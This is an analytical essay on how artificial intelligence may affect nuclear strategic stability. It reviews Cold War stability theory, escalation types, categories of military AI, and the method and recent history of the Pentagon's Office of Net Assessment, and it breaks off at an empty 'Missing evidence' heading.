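# Assessing AI's effect on strategic stability: net assessment and the study of particular weapons

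## Strategic stability, military AI and the choice of what to assess

Strategic stability is a condition in which no armed rival feels pressure to strike first or to escalate, unless it has deliberately chosen war. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s with nuclear bombers in mind. Scholars now apply it to artificial intelligence, and they disagree about whether AI, on balance, makes war between armed rivals, especially nuclear-armed ones, more or less likely.

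They also disagree about how to find out. Armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear systems, so there is little experience to study. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lays out plausible arguments on both sides and finds no evidence that could decide between them. Software that spots a missile launch sooner might give a president more time to think. But it would have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and it might raise a false alarm that nobody catches.

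### Where the idea came from

Horowitz defines strategic stability as a situation in which two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power, in intentions as well as capabilities, so that none of them needs to start or escalate a war unless it does so deliberately. War remains possible, since a government may decide that a challenge to its core interests leaves it no other choice. The word "deliberate" needs care, because a government that launches its missiles because it expects to lose them within the hour also acts on purpose, and stability is supposed to rule out such a launch.

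The worry goes back to *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958). Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force, argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after absorbing an attack. Strategists now call this second-strike capability. He was disputing the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides made an attack suicidal and therefore unthinkable. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

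A reliable retaliatory force is hard to build, and Wohlstetter listed six hurdles it has to clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. AI could affect nearly all of these, which is one reason the arguments about AI and stability cover so many subjects.

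The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the other half of the idea in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. The paper later became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

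Do such fears really feed on each other? Schelling built a small model to check. Each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack at once, *h* for a successful surprise attack and −*h* for suffering one. There is also some probability *P* that the other side attacks when it has no good reason to, through irrationality or a mistaken launch. Then:

- a side that holds back expects (1 − *P*) − *Ph*
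- a side that attacks expects (1 − *P*)*h*

Holding back is the better choice as long as *P* is smaller than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, each side holds back as long as the chance of an unreasoned attack by the other is below one half. If *h* is 0.9, both attack once that chance exceeds one in ten. Below the threshold the fears change neither side's choice, and above it both sides are certain to attack, whereas the burglar story suggests that the fears would build up gradually.

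The formula is much too simple to predict a war, but it helps sort the claims about AI. A technology can raise or lower *h*, the advantage of surprise, or *P*, the chance of an attack that makes no sense. Horowitz's concern that AI could help an attacker track missile launchers is about a higher *h*, and the concern about faulty warning software is about a higher *P*.

Historians dispute who deserves credit for the concept of strategic stability. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces "stability" to Schelling's early training in Keynesian economics, where he had modelled how a national economy recovers from shocks. On this account, Wohlstetter and other strategists then attached the word to basing policies they had settled on years earlier. Michael Gerson, in his chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), instead describes a set of ideas that many people assembled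 over the decade. If Wilson is right, strategists used the word almost from the start to make their existing preferences respectable, and an analyst who calls an AI system "destabilising" may be doing the same.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Most analysts divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability exists when no side in a confrontation has a reason to attack first for fear of being attacked. Arms-race stability exists when no side has a strong incentive to build more or different forces in response to a rival's. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines strategic stability this way. So does a chapter in PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), which calls this one of the narrowest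 definitions available.

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst who wrote another chapter of Colby and Gerson's collection, reports two broader definitions: the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and a world or region in which states live in harmony. He finds that Russian officials use the term loosely, and that many Chinese writers doubt it fits two countries as unequal as China and the United States. Some apparent disagreements about AI may therefore be disagreements about what the term means. For example, a surveillance drone that worsens relations between neighbours without giving either a reason to strike first is destabilising in the broadest sense but not in the narrow one. The narrow sense has the advantage that analysts can use it to judge whether a particular weapon is destabilising.

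The two halves can conflict. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate convincingly, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave fewer than 100, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a country with 200, more than 800 against one with 400, and more than 2,400 against one with 800. So an arms race in which both sides build more missiles can leave each less tempted to strike first. Schelling did not think such a simple model made a strong case for arms races, but it does mean that an analyst has to check the two kinds of stability separately.

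Acton thinks Cold War modellers relied too heavily on this sort of calculation. They tended to leave out panic and bad advice because they could not quantify them as they could the hardness of a silo or the accuracy of a missile. He also argues that a frightened government is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt the huge disarming strike that the models assumed.

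### Why balance is not stability

The military balance is the relative ability of two sides to achieve their aims in a given conflict. It is different from stability, though the two are easily confused.

Suppose two countries each have 2,000 bombers parked in the open, where only one in ten would survive a surprise attack. Their forces are equal, but if either country believes war is near, it can cut the force it faces from 2,000 bombers to 200 by striking first, and its rival can make the same calculation. Now suppose one country has 200 bombers and the other has 400, all in shelters that no attack can break. One force is twice as large as the other, but striking first would destroy no bombers, so neither country has a reason to hurry. These figures adapt Schelling's remark that 200 safe bombers may be worth as much as 2,000 with a ten per cent chance of survival.

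The first pair is dangerous because of counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Schelling called a weapon that can only kill civilians "profoundly defensive", because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. A weapon accurate enough to destroy missiles before they launch is more worrying. By the same reasoning, he thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect missile submarines, but that Americans should hope it failed. Robert McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its retaliatory forces invulnerable, because a government that feels safe from a first strike has less reason to launch one.

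Much of the writing on AI therefore focuses on submarines and truck-mounted missiles. Both survive by being hard to find, and AI may make them easier to find.

### Entanglement and the kinds of escalation

In practice, the two sides' nuclear forces are entangled with their other forces, a complication the discussion so far has left out. Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces, sensors and command systems, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article on AI as a threat to strategic stability, counts three things as entanglement: missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and conventional weapons that can reach nuclear forces or their command systems. Suppose a country uses one radar both to direct its air defences and to watch for nuclear missiles.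 An enemy that bombs the radar to protect its own pilots also removes the country's warning of a nuclear attack, whether or not it means to. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, judged that the risk of nuclear war was growing, partly because of technological developments.

The radar example involves escalation that nobody planned. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation can happen in three ways.

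Escalation is deliberate when a state chooses it. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare because it hoped for a decisive advantage, but the decision instead drew the United States into the war.

**Inadvertent** escalation happens when one side takes a deliberate action that it did not expect the other side to see as escalatory. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. No one had used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the strike as a major escalation.

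**Accidental** escalation results from a technical failure or an unauthorised act. It nearly happened in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely showed an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to a more impressive machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or one's own judgment.

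The Bosnian case shows the difficulty of assessing a weapon from its specifications, because no data about the cruise missile would have revealed how Belgrade would interpret it. Thresholds exist in people's minds, and Morgan and colleagues point out that leaders sometimes have no settled view of where theirs lie until an opponent crosses one.

### What counts as military AI

Boulanin and colleagues use "artificial intelligence" for a wide set of computing techniques that solve problems only human thought could solve before. What counts as AI changes over time. For example, people once thought a computer that won at chess would be intelligent, but after one won, they considered it programming. Horowitz advises naming the specific use, and the uses that matter here fall into roughly five groups.

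Sensing covers detecting patterns in data from radars, satellites or underwater microphones, for example to spot a missile launch or track a submarine. Targeting covers recognising and ranking things to shoot at, which air-defence systems have done with some form of AI since the 1970s. Navigation includes guiding a vehicle that flies too fast for a human to steer. Decision support means software that sifts intelligence or proposes options to a commander. Autonomy is a machine's ability to pursue an assigned task through its own sensing, planning and choices. Johnson gives the example of Israel's Harop, an aircraft that can circle for long periods until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Its software distinguishes such a machine from a remotely controlled drone, which may have a similar airframe.

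None of these is a weapon. An algorithm that recognises missile launchers in photographs poses no threat until someone connects it to a camera, a communications link and a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues call AI a "portfolio" technology and repeat a comparison with electricity, which made many other things more useful. Johnson likewise doubts that AI alone would transform strategy. War was speeding up, and nuclear and conventional systems were becoming more mixed, before modern AI arrived, and Johnson treats AI as a force multiplier for those trends rather than their cause.

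This makes AI hard to assess. Inspectors can count warheads, but they have no comparable way to count or verify AI. Its effect also depends on the system around it. Image recognition that helps one country hunt another's launchers increases the value of a surprise attack, while similar software in a warning centre might prevent a mistaken launch. AI can affect stability even if it doesn't work or doesn't exist. Boulanin and colleagues note that a government may see a rival's investment in AI as a future threat to its second-strike capability and respond now, perhaps by putting its nuclear weapons on higher alert.

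### Two ways to choose the subject

An analyst who wants to know what AI does to stability has to decide how much to examine at once. One option is net assessment, a long-term comparison of competing sides that covers their forces, doctrine, organisations, perceptions and reactions to each other. Applied to this question, it would weigh every stabilising and destabilising effect of AI on all the rivals concerned. The other option is domain-specific analysis, the study of one type of weapon or mission at a time. ("Domain" here is not limited to the military's land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.)

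Johnson explicitly declines to offer a net assessment of all the ways AI could influence strategic stability, and instead examines two examples, autonomous swarms and hypersonic weapons. An autonomous swarm is a group of many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another without a human steering each one. A hypersonic weapon is a manoeuvring missile or glide vehicle that flies within the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. In the same year, Boulanin and colleagues took a much broader approach, examining eight nuclear-armed states and a wide range of AI uses. They judged it too early to determine the net effect.

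## How net assessment is done

In *Net Assessment*, a practical guide for military officers, Paul Bracken (2006) explains that "net" means what it does in net profit. A company subtracts its costs from its revenue to see what it has earned, and a net assessor considers the actions of both sides before judging how their competition is going. The Pentagon calls the opponent Red and its own side Blue. Bracken, a professor at Yale, had worked with the method's practitioners for many years, and he writes as an admirer.

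### Origins

Andrew Marshall, the main developer of net assessment, spent 25 years at RAND, where Wohlstetter also worked. According to *Andrew Marshall*, a podcast from the London defence institute RUSI, Henry Kissinger then recruited him to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. His job there was to apply RAND's ideas about long-term competition with the Soviet Union.

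In 1973 the White House ordered national net assessments, and Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, agreed to create an Office of Net Assessment in the Pentagon. Marshall ran it from November 1973 until January 2015, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026).

Bracken traces the need for such an office to a failure in the 1950s, when RAND analysts were estimating the Soviet nuclear threat. The Soviet Union's long-range bombers, the Bison and the Bear, had such unreliable engines that few could have crossed the Arctic to reach the United States. Only a handful of intelligence officials knew this, and secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. So RAND overstated Soviet striking power, and its readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

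Large organisations divide big problems among departments. In the American case, intelligence agencies studied Red, the armed forces planned for Blue, and each guarded its secrets, so nobody combined their work. Bracken thinks the National Security Council is too busy coordinating the government's daily business to do it. Marshall's office was supposed to fill that gap.

Bracken doesn't name the RAND studies or cite a source for the engine trouble, so the story is better as an illustration than as a measure of how wrong RAND was.

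### Six perspectives

Bracken calls net assessment a practice, similar to running a business. He means that it is a set of skills people can improve, rather than an art or a science. He describes six perspectives and says that using them together makes the method distinctive.

The most basic element of net assessment is strategic interaction. An analyst who works out what Blue should build also has to work out what Red will do in response. Game theorists do this with models like Schelling's, which treat each side as a single mind choosing its best move. Bracken reports that game theory has never been very useful in net assessment, because real responses come from large organisations that divide a problem up and then combine the answers, often badly. Red's response may depend on a bureaucratic habit that appears in none of its official plans.

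Net assessors also look at longer periods than most officials do. Officials tend to focus on the news or the four- and eight-year cycle of American administrations, which makes slow changes hard to see. China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 by 2006. An average increase of about 40 a year might not alarm an analyst watching only for an imminent attack, but over two decades it transformed the military position.

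Beliefs about power also tend to change more slowly than power itself. Bracken's example is the journalist John Gunther, who wrote in 1941 that everyone knew Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. Gunther had interviewed leaders in six countries that summer, and the claim had been true for nearly a century. Within months, Japan's victories showed that Britain was a distant third. Marshall's office therefore sponsored work in the 1970s on how public opinion and elite beliefs related to the actual military balance.

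A third habit is to look for important problems that nobody is studying. In the 1970s, the Pentagon had studied many ways a nuclear war might start, but not how one might end. Bracken attended a Pentagon briefing that decade where Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, said that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When a sceptical official asked how anyone could be, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it.

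Problems of this kind can grow out of decisions that each look sensible on their own. Bracken cites Britain's failure to face the danger of Hitler in the 1930s and American strategy in Vietnam. Day to day, the choices kept most people content without too much sacrifice, but over the years they added up to disaster. He recommends regularly asking where an organisation's current course will lead if nobody changes it.

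The fourth perspective is bureaucratic behaviour. It is tempting to look at a rival's weapons and infer a plan. Soviet weapons design bureaus with political influence or famous engineers, however, consistently got more than their share of the money, whether or not their products exploited an American weakness. An American analyst who assumed that every Soviet missile had a carefully chosen strategic purpose would have been reading intentions into the results of office politics. For anyone studying stability this is a serious error, because a force that looks designed for a first strike may have a much duller explanation. (It could still be used for one, of course.)

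Strategic asymmetries are differences in how the competitors operate. Bracken gives the example of General Motors, which in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler, companies that used the same technology and hired from the same labour markets. It paid little attention to Toyota and Nissan, which handled production and inventory quite differently, and then lost market share for thirty years. His military example is a difference that a count of warheads wouldn't reveal. After the Cold War, Americans came to regard nuclear weapons as relics, while China, India, Pakistan and others were learning how to use them in their strategies.

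Finally, a strategy has many parts that need to work together. "A strong military second to none" is too vague to assess, because it doesn't specify who gets the money, what tactics the forces will use, or whether a particular ally adds to American power or reduces it. Bracken also warns against treating a competition as only a head-to-head rivalry, since access to energy or influence over a region may matter as much. Net assessors rarely recommend a particular strategy, because they regard that as the policymaker's job, but they try to identify what any good strategy must include.

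### Four tools

Analysts apply these perspectives mostly through scenarios, wargames, trend analysis and considered judgment. A scenario describes how a situation might unfold, such as a blockade that neither side wants to abandon. In a wargame, people play the opposing governments or commanders, so the adversary's reactions come from players rather than a formula. Trend analysis follows a quantity over many years, such as the number of missiles facing Taiwan. Considered judgment is an experienced analyst's interpretation of the results of the other three methods.

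Bracken prefers all four because an analyst can use them before the problem has much structure. By contrast, an analyst can calculate the best mix of bombers and missiles only after someone has settled the goal, the available options and how each option serves the goal. Net assessors seldom get problems that are already so well defined.

Net assessment can use numbers. Bracken admires early operations research, which used scientific methods to advise military commanders. He describes a study of British fighter losses in the Battle of France in 1940, which the study's leader called an impromptu two-hour job. By his account, it led Britain to evacuate its army from the continent instead of reinforcing it. Bracken advises analysts to "model simple and think complex", which means using a few numbers that everyone can follow and then spending a long time on what they mean.

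### A worked example

The Soviet bombers show how this might go in practice. The figures here are purely illustrative.

Suppose an American analyst wants to know how many bombers would get through in a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union has 100. If 90 per cent complete the flight and half of those get past American fighters, then:

100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 bombers reach their targets.

Now someone tells the analyst about the engines, and it turns out that only 30 per cent would complete the flight:

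100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 bombers reach their targets.

The threat is a third of what it seemed. The calculation needs facts about both sides. Soviet engine records alone would give 30 bombers arriving over North America, and American air-defence records alone would give only a share of an unknown number of bombers.

So far this comparison covers only one point in time. Suppose Soviet engineers could repair the engines within five years, so that 80 per cent of the bombers complete the flight. The number reaching their targets would rise to 40 without the Soviet Union building any new aircraft, so the American advantage would be large but temporary. The repairs may depend on the design bureaus, since an influential one might prefer money for a new bomber to fixing an old one. The analyst would also want to know whether Moscow was relying on bombers at all, or was putting its effort into missiles.

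If Washington mistakenly believes that 45 bombers would get through, it may buy many more fighters. Soviet planners may respond by building more bombers, in which case the mistake will have helped to create the threat Washington feared.

The finished assessment would go to the secretary of defense. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the office's original task as assessing the current state of the competition with the Soviet Union, its trends, each side's advantages, and the problems and opportunities likely to follow. In this example, the current state is 15 bombers, the trend is towards 40, the advantage is American air defence against a fragile fleet, and the opportunity is a few years to prepare.

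To judge whether the situation is stable, the analyst has to repeat the exercise from the Soviet point of view. The directive that set out the director's duties, as the OSD Historical Office summarises it, called for comparing American military power with that of other countries to identify threats and opportunities for the United States. In terms of the military balance, bad Soviet engines help the United States. But they also weaken the Soviet Union's second-strike capability, which gives Soviet leaders who know about them more reason to launch early in a crisis.

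### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Net assessment developed alongside systems analysis, in which analysts compare the costs and effects of different options to find the best one. A systems analyst might calculate which combination of shelters and scattered bases would save the most American bombers per dollar in a given Soviet attack. A net assessor would ask whether the air force would build the shelters, and how the Soviet Union would change its attack if it did. Bracken says the two approaches diverged early, partly because systems analysts rarely accounted for bureaucratic behaviour.

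An intelligence estimate covers the adversary. The information about the engine faults was good intelligence, but it became part of a net assessment only when somebody compared it with American defences and war plans.

Technology assessment concerns what a device can do and when it will be ready. A net assessor needs that information but also looks at the people who will run the device. In 2006 Bracken saw defence institutions in China, India, Iran and Israel changing as they adopted advanced technology, with civilian scientists gaining influence and infantry generals losing it. He thought many studies of nuclear proliferation missed this because they treated each government as one rational actor.

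Net assessment overlaps with domain-specific analysis, because a functional net assessment studies a single domain. It compares one kind of force or mission, such as strategic nuclear forces or anti-submarine warfare, wherever it operates. Regional net assessments compare everything that two sides could bring to one area, such as Central Europe during the Cold War.

So the breadth of the subject can't distinguish the two methods. A study of hypersonic missiles alone could be a net assessment if it covered both sides' forces, organisations and likely reactions over a couple of decades, while a survey of every military use of AI would not be one if it merely listed what each system can do. Anyone who wants an overall verdict from functional assessments still has to combine the nuclear assessment with the naval one.

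### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about the office is its secrecy. It produced classified studies that looked 20 to 30 years ahead, and outsiders found it hard to judge whether these were worth the money. In February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley questioned whether the Pentagon still needed the office. He asked for information on its net assessments since 2007 and a decade of its contracts, and said he feared "financial waste", according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025).

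The bomber story gives a good reason for classifying net assessments. The errors they are meant to correct can come from secrets, so the people correcting them need access to those secrets. But anyone who sees only a published summary, like RAND's readers in the 1950s, cannot know what has been left out.

A second complaint is that net assessment has no repeatable procedure. Two competent analysts could reach different conclusions from the same facts, and a third would have no agreed way to decide between them. Bracken more or less accepts this. He compares the field to Wall Street, where everyone has roughly the same information but some make much more money than others.

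The comparison with traders is not very reassuring. A trader finds out within days or months whether a bet has paid off, but an analyst who estimated the chance of nuclear war in 1985 never gets a comparable result, because the absence of war is consistent with a wide range of estimates. Even for traders, it takes a long record to tell the skilled from the lucky.

Bracken's criticism of the alternative, complex modelling, is stronger. He argues that modellers often choose assumptions because they make the modelling easier, and say little about how uncertain the relationships between the variables are. Acton made a similar point about Cold War modellers who left out panic. But a model's weaknesses don't show that expert judgment does better. A simple written model has at least one advantage over judgment alone, because a reader who doubts the 30 per cent figure in the bomber example can substitute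 another and see how the result changes.

This leads to the third complaint, that the conclusions are hard to test. A 20-year forecast can't be fully checked for 20 years, and by then its authors have usually moved on to other work. A successful warning may also look wrong because people acted on it. Bracken credits net assessors with seeing in the 1980s that Asia would become an arena of military competition, when hardly anyone saw an immediate problem there outside Korea. That looks like a success, but he doesn't list the forecasts that failed, so readers can't work out a success rate from his account.

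Marshall's reputation abroad doesn't settle the matter either. RUSI recounts that a former KGB officer called him the "grey cardinal" of an American revolution in military affairs, and that Chinese officers claimed to have translated every word he wrote. This is evidence that rivals took him seriously. It also suggests that rivals may react to a published assessment, which would be awkward for the method.

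Bracken's better defence is the one in the Kahn story. He thinks large organisations often fail to make any estimate at all. Two junior people working for two days may notice that nobody has a plan for ending a nuclear war, even though they will not produce a reliable theory of how such wars end. This is a persuasive reason to let net assessors choose neglected questions, but a much weaker reason to trust their answers, particularly when the answer is a single verdict on whether things are getting safer or more dangerous.

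The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that the office's influence often depended on the defence secretary's priorities and relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld, for instance, relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. A close relationship with the secretary can help the office get an unwelcome finding heard, but it leaves the office vulnerable when a new secretary takes over.

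### The office since 2025

On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, abolished the office. In a memo obtained by Breaking Defense, he ordered the Pentagon to move the civilian staff to other jobs, return military personnel to their services and cancel the office's contracts. Many of those contracts were probably with Washington think tanks and research organisations. The memo also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan the rebuilding of the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. A Pentagon spokesman said the decision would direct resources to the "most pressing national security challenges".

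Critics objected that the office had existed to look beyond pressing challenges. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argued that the closure would shift the Pentagon towards short-term priorities, weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy and raise the risk of miscalculation. The pressure for short-term work was not new, though. When James Baker succeeded Marshall in 2015, the press reported that Ashton Carter, then defence secretary, wanted work on near-term threats as well as the traditional long-range studies.

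The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, with a smaller budget. Yet in August 2026 the OSD Historical Office (2026) still listed the office and the director's post as disestablished, with no mention of a restoration and no director after Baker. The register may be out of date, or the head of the revived office may not be senior enough to appear in it. Either way, the director's role as a principal adviser to the secretary does not seem to have returned.

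Britain has had a counterpart since 2022, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge in the Ministry of Defence. "Challenge" refers to testing the ministry's own plans and assumptions. Marshall's office also did this in practice, though the American register's summary of the director's duties does not mention it.

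## What a full net assessment of AI and stability would require

Andrew Marshall called a net assessment "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. *Surviving and shaping long term competitions*, an essay on using the method outside the Pentagon, quotes his full description, which also covers training, logistics, design habits and purchasing. An analyst who compared all of this would know a lot about the military balance. To learn whether AI makes war more likely, the analyst would also have to work out what each side has reason to do, given its forces and its beliefs about those forces. CNAS (2023) recommended a net assessment of China's military AI capabilities, which would answer only part of that question.

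Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, names four pillars of the method: long-term trends, military doctrine, asymmetries between the competitors, and scenarios for testing hypotheses. Applying them to AI and stability takes roughly ten steps:

1. Name the rivals.
2. Describe the situation as it would be without the AI.
3. List the uses of AI on every side.
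4. Trace the pathway from each use to somebody's incentive to strike, escalate or build more weapons.
5. Add the countermeasures the other side would take.
6. Add what each side believes about its own AI and its rival's.
7. Add how each side's organisations adopt technology.
8. Set a time horizon.
9. Estimate interaction effects, meaning the difference between what two technologies do together and the sum of what each does alone.
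10. State a rule for adding up the results.

### From a use of AI to a reason to strike

Suppose country A has software that finds truck-mounted missile launchers in drone and satellite images, and country B relies on 100 such launchers to retaliate. If A's human analysts could already find 40 launchers, and the software raises that to 60, the AI accounts for 20. Anyone who leaves out the baseline of 40 will attribute all 60 to the AI.

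Baselines are hard to establish, partly because armed forces automated parts of their nuclear systems long before modern AI. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an example, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that relayed the launch order. Perimeter used no machine learning, so its dangers belong in the baseline.

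Even after finding a launcher, A has to send its location to a weapon, and the launcher may have driven off by the time the weapon arrives. Horowitz points out that a disarming strike would require A to track launchers all over a large country at once, while B tried to hide them. In the last step of the pathway, B's leaders have to hear about the software, fear for their missiles and decide to launch early or raise their alert level.

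Some pathways start with ordinary software. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays this account from CNN. Its title goes further than the facts, since nobody knows how China would have reacted to an interception. But the case matters for the list of uses, because a list limited to AI in weapons would omit it.

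B's countermeasures might reverse the result. Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, discusses this possibility in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), citing the analyst Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve deception. If B can use AI to make convincing decoys, A may be less sure of where the launchers are than before either side had AI.

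### Beliefs and organisations

Horowitz expects beliefs about a military technology to pass through three periods. At first people overrate it, and officers may defer to software that isn't good enough. Then, often after accidents, people underrate it even as it improves, and may do without a warning system that would have exposed a false alarm. He cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Finally, with experience, people's expectations come to match the technology's performance.

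He calls this model notional, and some products, such as DVD players, were never hyped. If the model is roughly right, though, the same software could be destabilising in one decade and stabilising in the next. Two rivals could also be in different periods at the same time, with one trusting its system too much and the other too little.

How much risk a country takes with AI may depend on how safe it already feels. Horowitz thinks a state confident in its second-strike capability has little reason to risk automation, while North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted. He also suggests that autocrats may prefer automated systems because they don't trust their soldiers to carry out a launch order. Both ideas are plausible, but he offers them as predictions still to be tested.

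Organisations often do things that a sensible outsider would not predict. *Surviving and shaping long term competitions* recounts how RAND analysts in the early Cold War expected the Soviet Union to move its bomber bases deep inland, where American bombers would struggle to reach them. Instead, the Soviet air force kept using vulnerable runways on the country's edges, built before it had longer-range aircraft. With AI, the analyst has to understand companies as well, because private firms develop much of the technology and, as Lonergan notes, may not share their governments' interests.

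### Counting the judgments

A purely illustrative count gives an idea of the work involved. There are nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each could face any of the other eight, so:

9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs

Suppose the analyst considers six uses of AI, namely sensing, targeting, navigation, decision support, autonomy and cyber operations. Suppose there are also three kinds of stability to judge: crisis stability, arms-race stability, and the absence of pressure to escalate once a conventional war has begun. Then:

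36 × 6 × 3 = 648 judgments

This count treats each use as shared by both countries in a pair. If A's sensing and B's sensing need separate judgments, the total doubles to 1,296. Each pair of countries then has twelve uses, which form 66 combinations of two, so checking for interactions would add 66 × 36 × 3 = 7,128 judgments.

Most of these would be a waste of time, since nobody expects countries such as Britain and France to fight. An analyst who kept only the five tensest pairs would start with 90 judgments, which a small team could manage. But rivalries are connected. If American software for hunting launchers leads China to build more missiles, India may respond to China, and Pakistan to India. A study of India and Pakistan alone would find an arms race but miss its cause. The count also leaves out countries without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine, over which nuclear powers might fight.

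### Why the signs may not add

One use of AI can have opposite effects on crisis stability and arms race stability, so analysts cannot simply mark each judgment plus or minus and add them up. An uncrewed submarine that stays at sea for months might give a country with few nuclear weapons a more reliable way to retaliate, and so less reason to strike early in a crisis. But the country's rival might then build more ships to hunt submarines, and the country might respond by building more submarines.

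The same use of AI can also reassure one side and alarm the other. A may want its software for finding launchers only to see whether B is preparing to attack, but B has good reason to think the software is for a first strike. Lonergan finds a similar conflict in speed. Faster AI-enabled attacks can make a threat of punishment more credible, but an opponent has little reason to comply unless it believes that complying will spare it. That is harder to believe if the attack is too fast to call off.

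According to *Surviving and shaping long term competitions*, American net assessors noticed during the Cold War that Soviet officials kept buying expensive air defences in response to better American bombers, even though missiles could have destroyed the Soviet Union anyway. The United States could therefore make its rival waste money by building bombers. The essay concedes that American policies which played on Soviet fears of a surprise attack may also have made accidental or inadvertent nuclear war more likely. The assessment of the military balance was accurate, but the competition it supported may have damaged stability.

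Counting signs can mislead even when every effect is on the same scale. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of the 36 pairs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of war each year, or about 36 in 10,000 altogether. AI halves the chance for 35 pairs but raises it to 30 in 10,000 for the other one. The new total is about:

35 × 0.5 + 30 = 47.5 in 10,000

If AI made 35 relationships safer and one more dangerous, the overall risk could still rise by about a third. Any rule for combining the effects therefore has to account for the size of each one, and probably also for how destructive each war would be. Nobody has reliable probabilities to use in the rule, but an analyst should state it anyway, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a verdict of "destabilising" depends on many small effects or on one large guess.

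### A 20-year horizon

Marshall's office looked 20 to 30 years ahead, and Skypek gives scenarios a span of 20 to 25 years. AI changes substantially over much shorter periods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

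At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold each year. After 20 years, models would complete tasks that would take a person longer than the age of the universe, so an analyst can't just extrapolate the trend.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and none of this measures weapons. Horowitz notes that monitoring missile submarines with underwater drones and sensors would require better batteries and smaller electronics, and that communicating underwater is physically difficult. Armed forces also need time to buy a system and train people to use it. A judgment about how image-recognition software affects a submarine may therefore be out of date in a year, although the submarine will remain in service for decades.

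One option is to forecast submarines, missile numbers and budgets over 20 years, but treat AI capabilities separately, as a set of scenarios to revise every few months. *Surviving and shaping long term competitions* similarly suggests that an issue moving as fast as AI needs quicker ways to form an overall view. But frequent revision pulls analysts back towards the news cycle, which net assessment was supposed to help them escape.

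### Missing evidence

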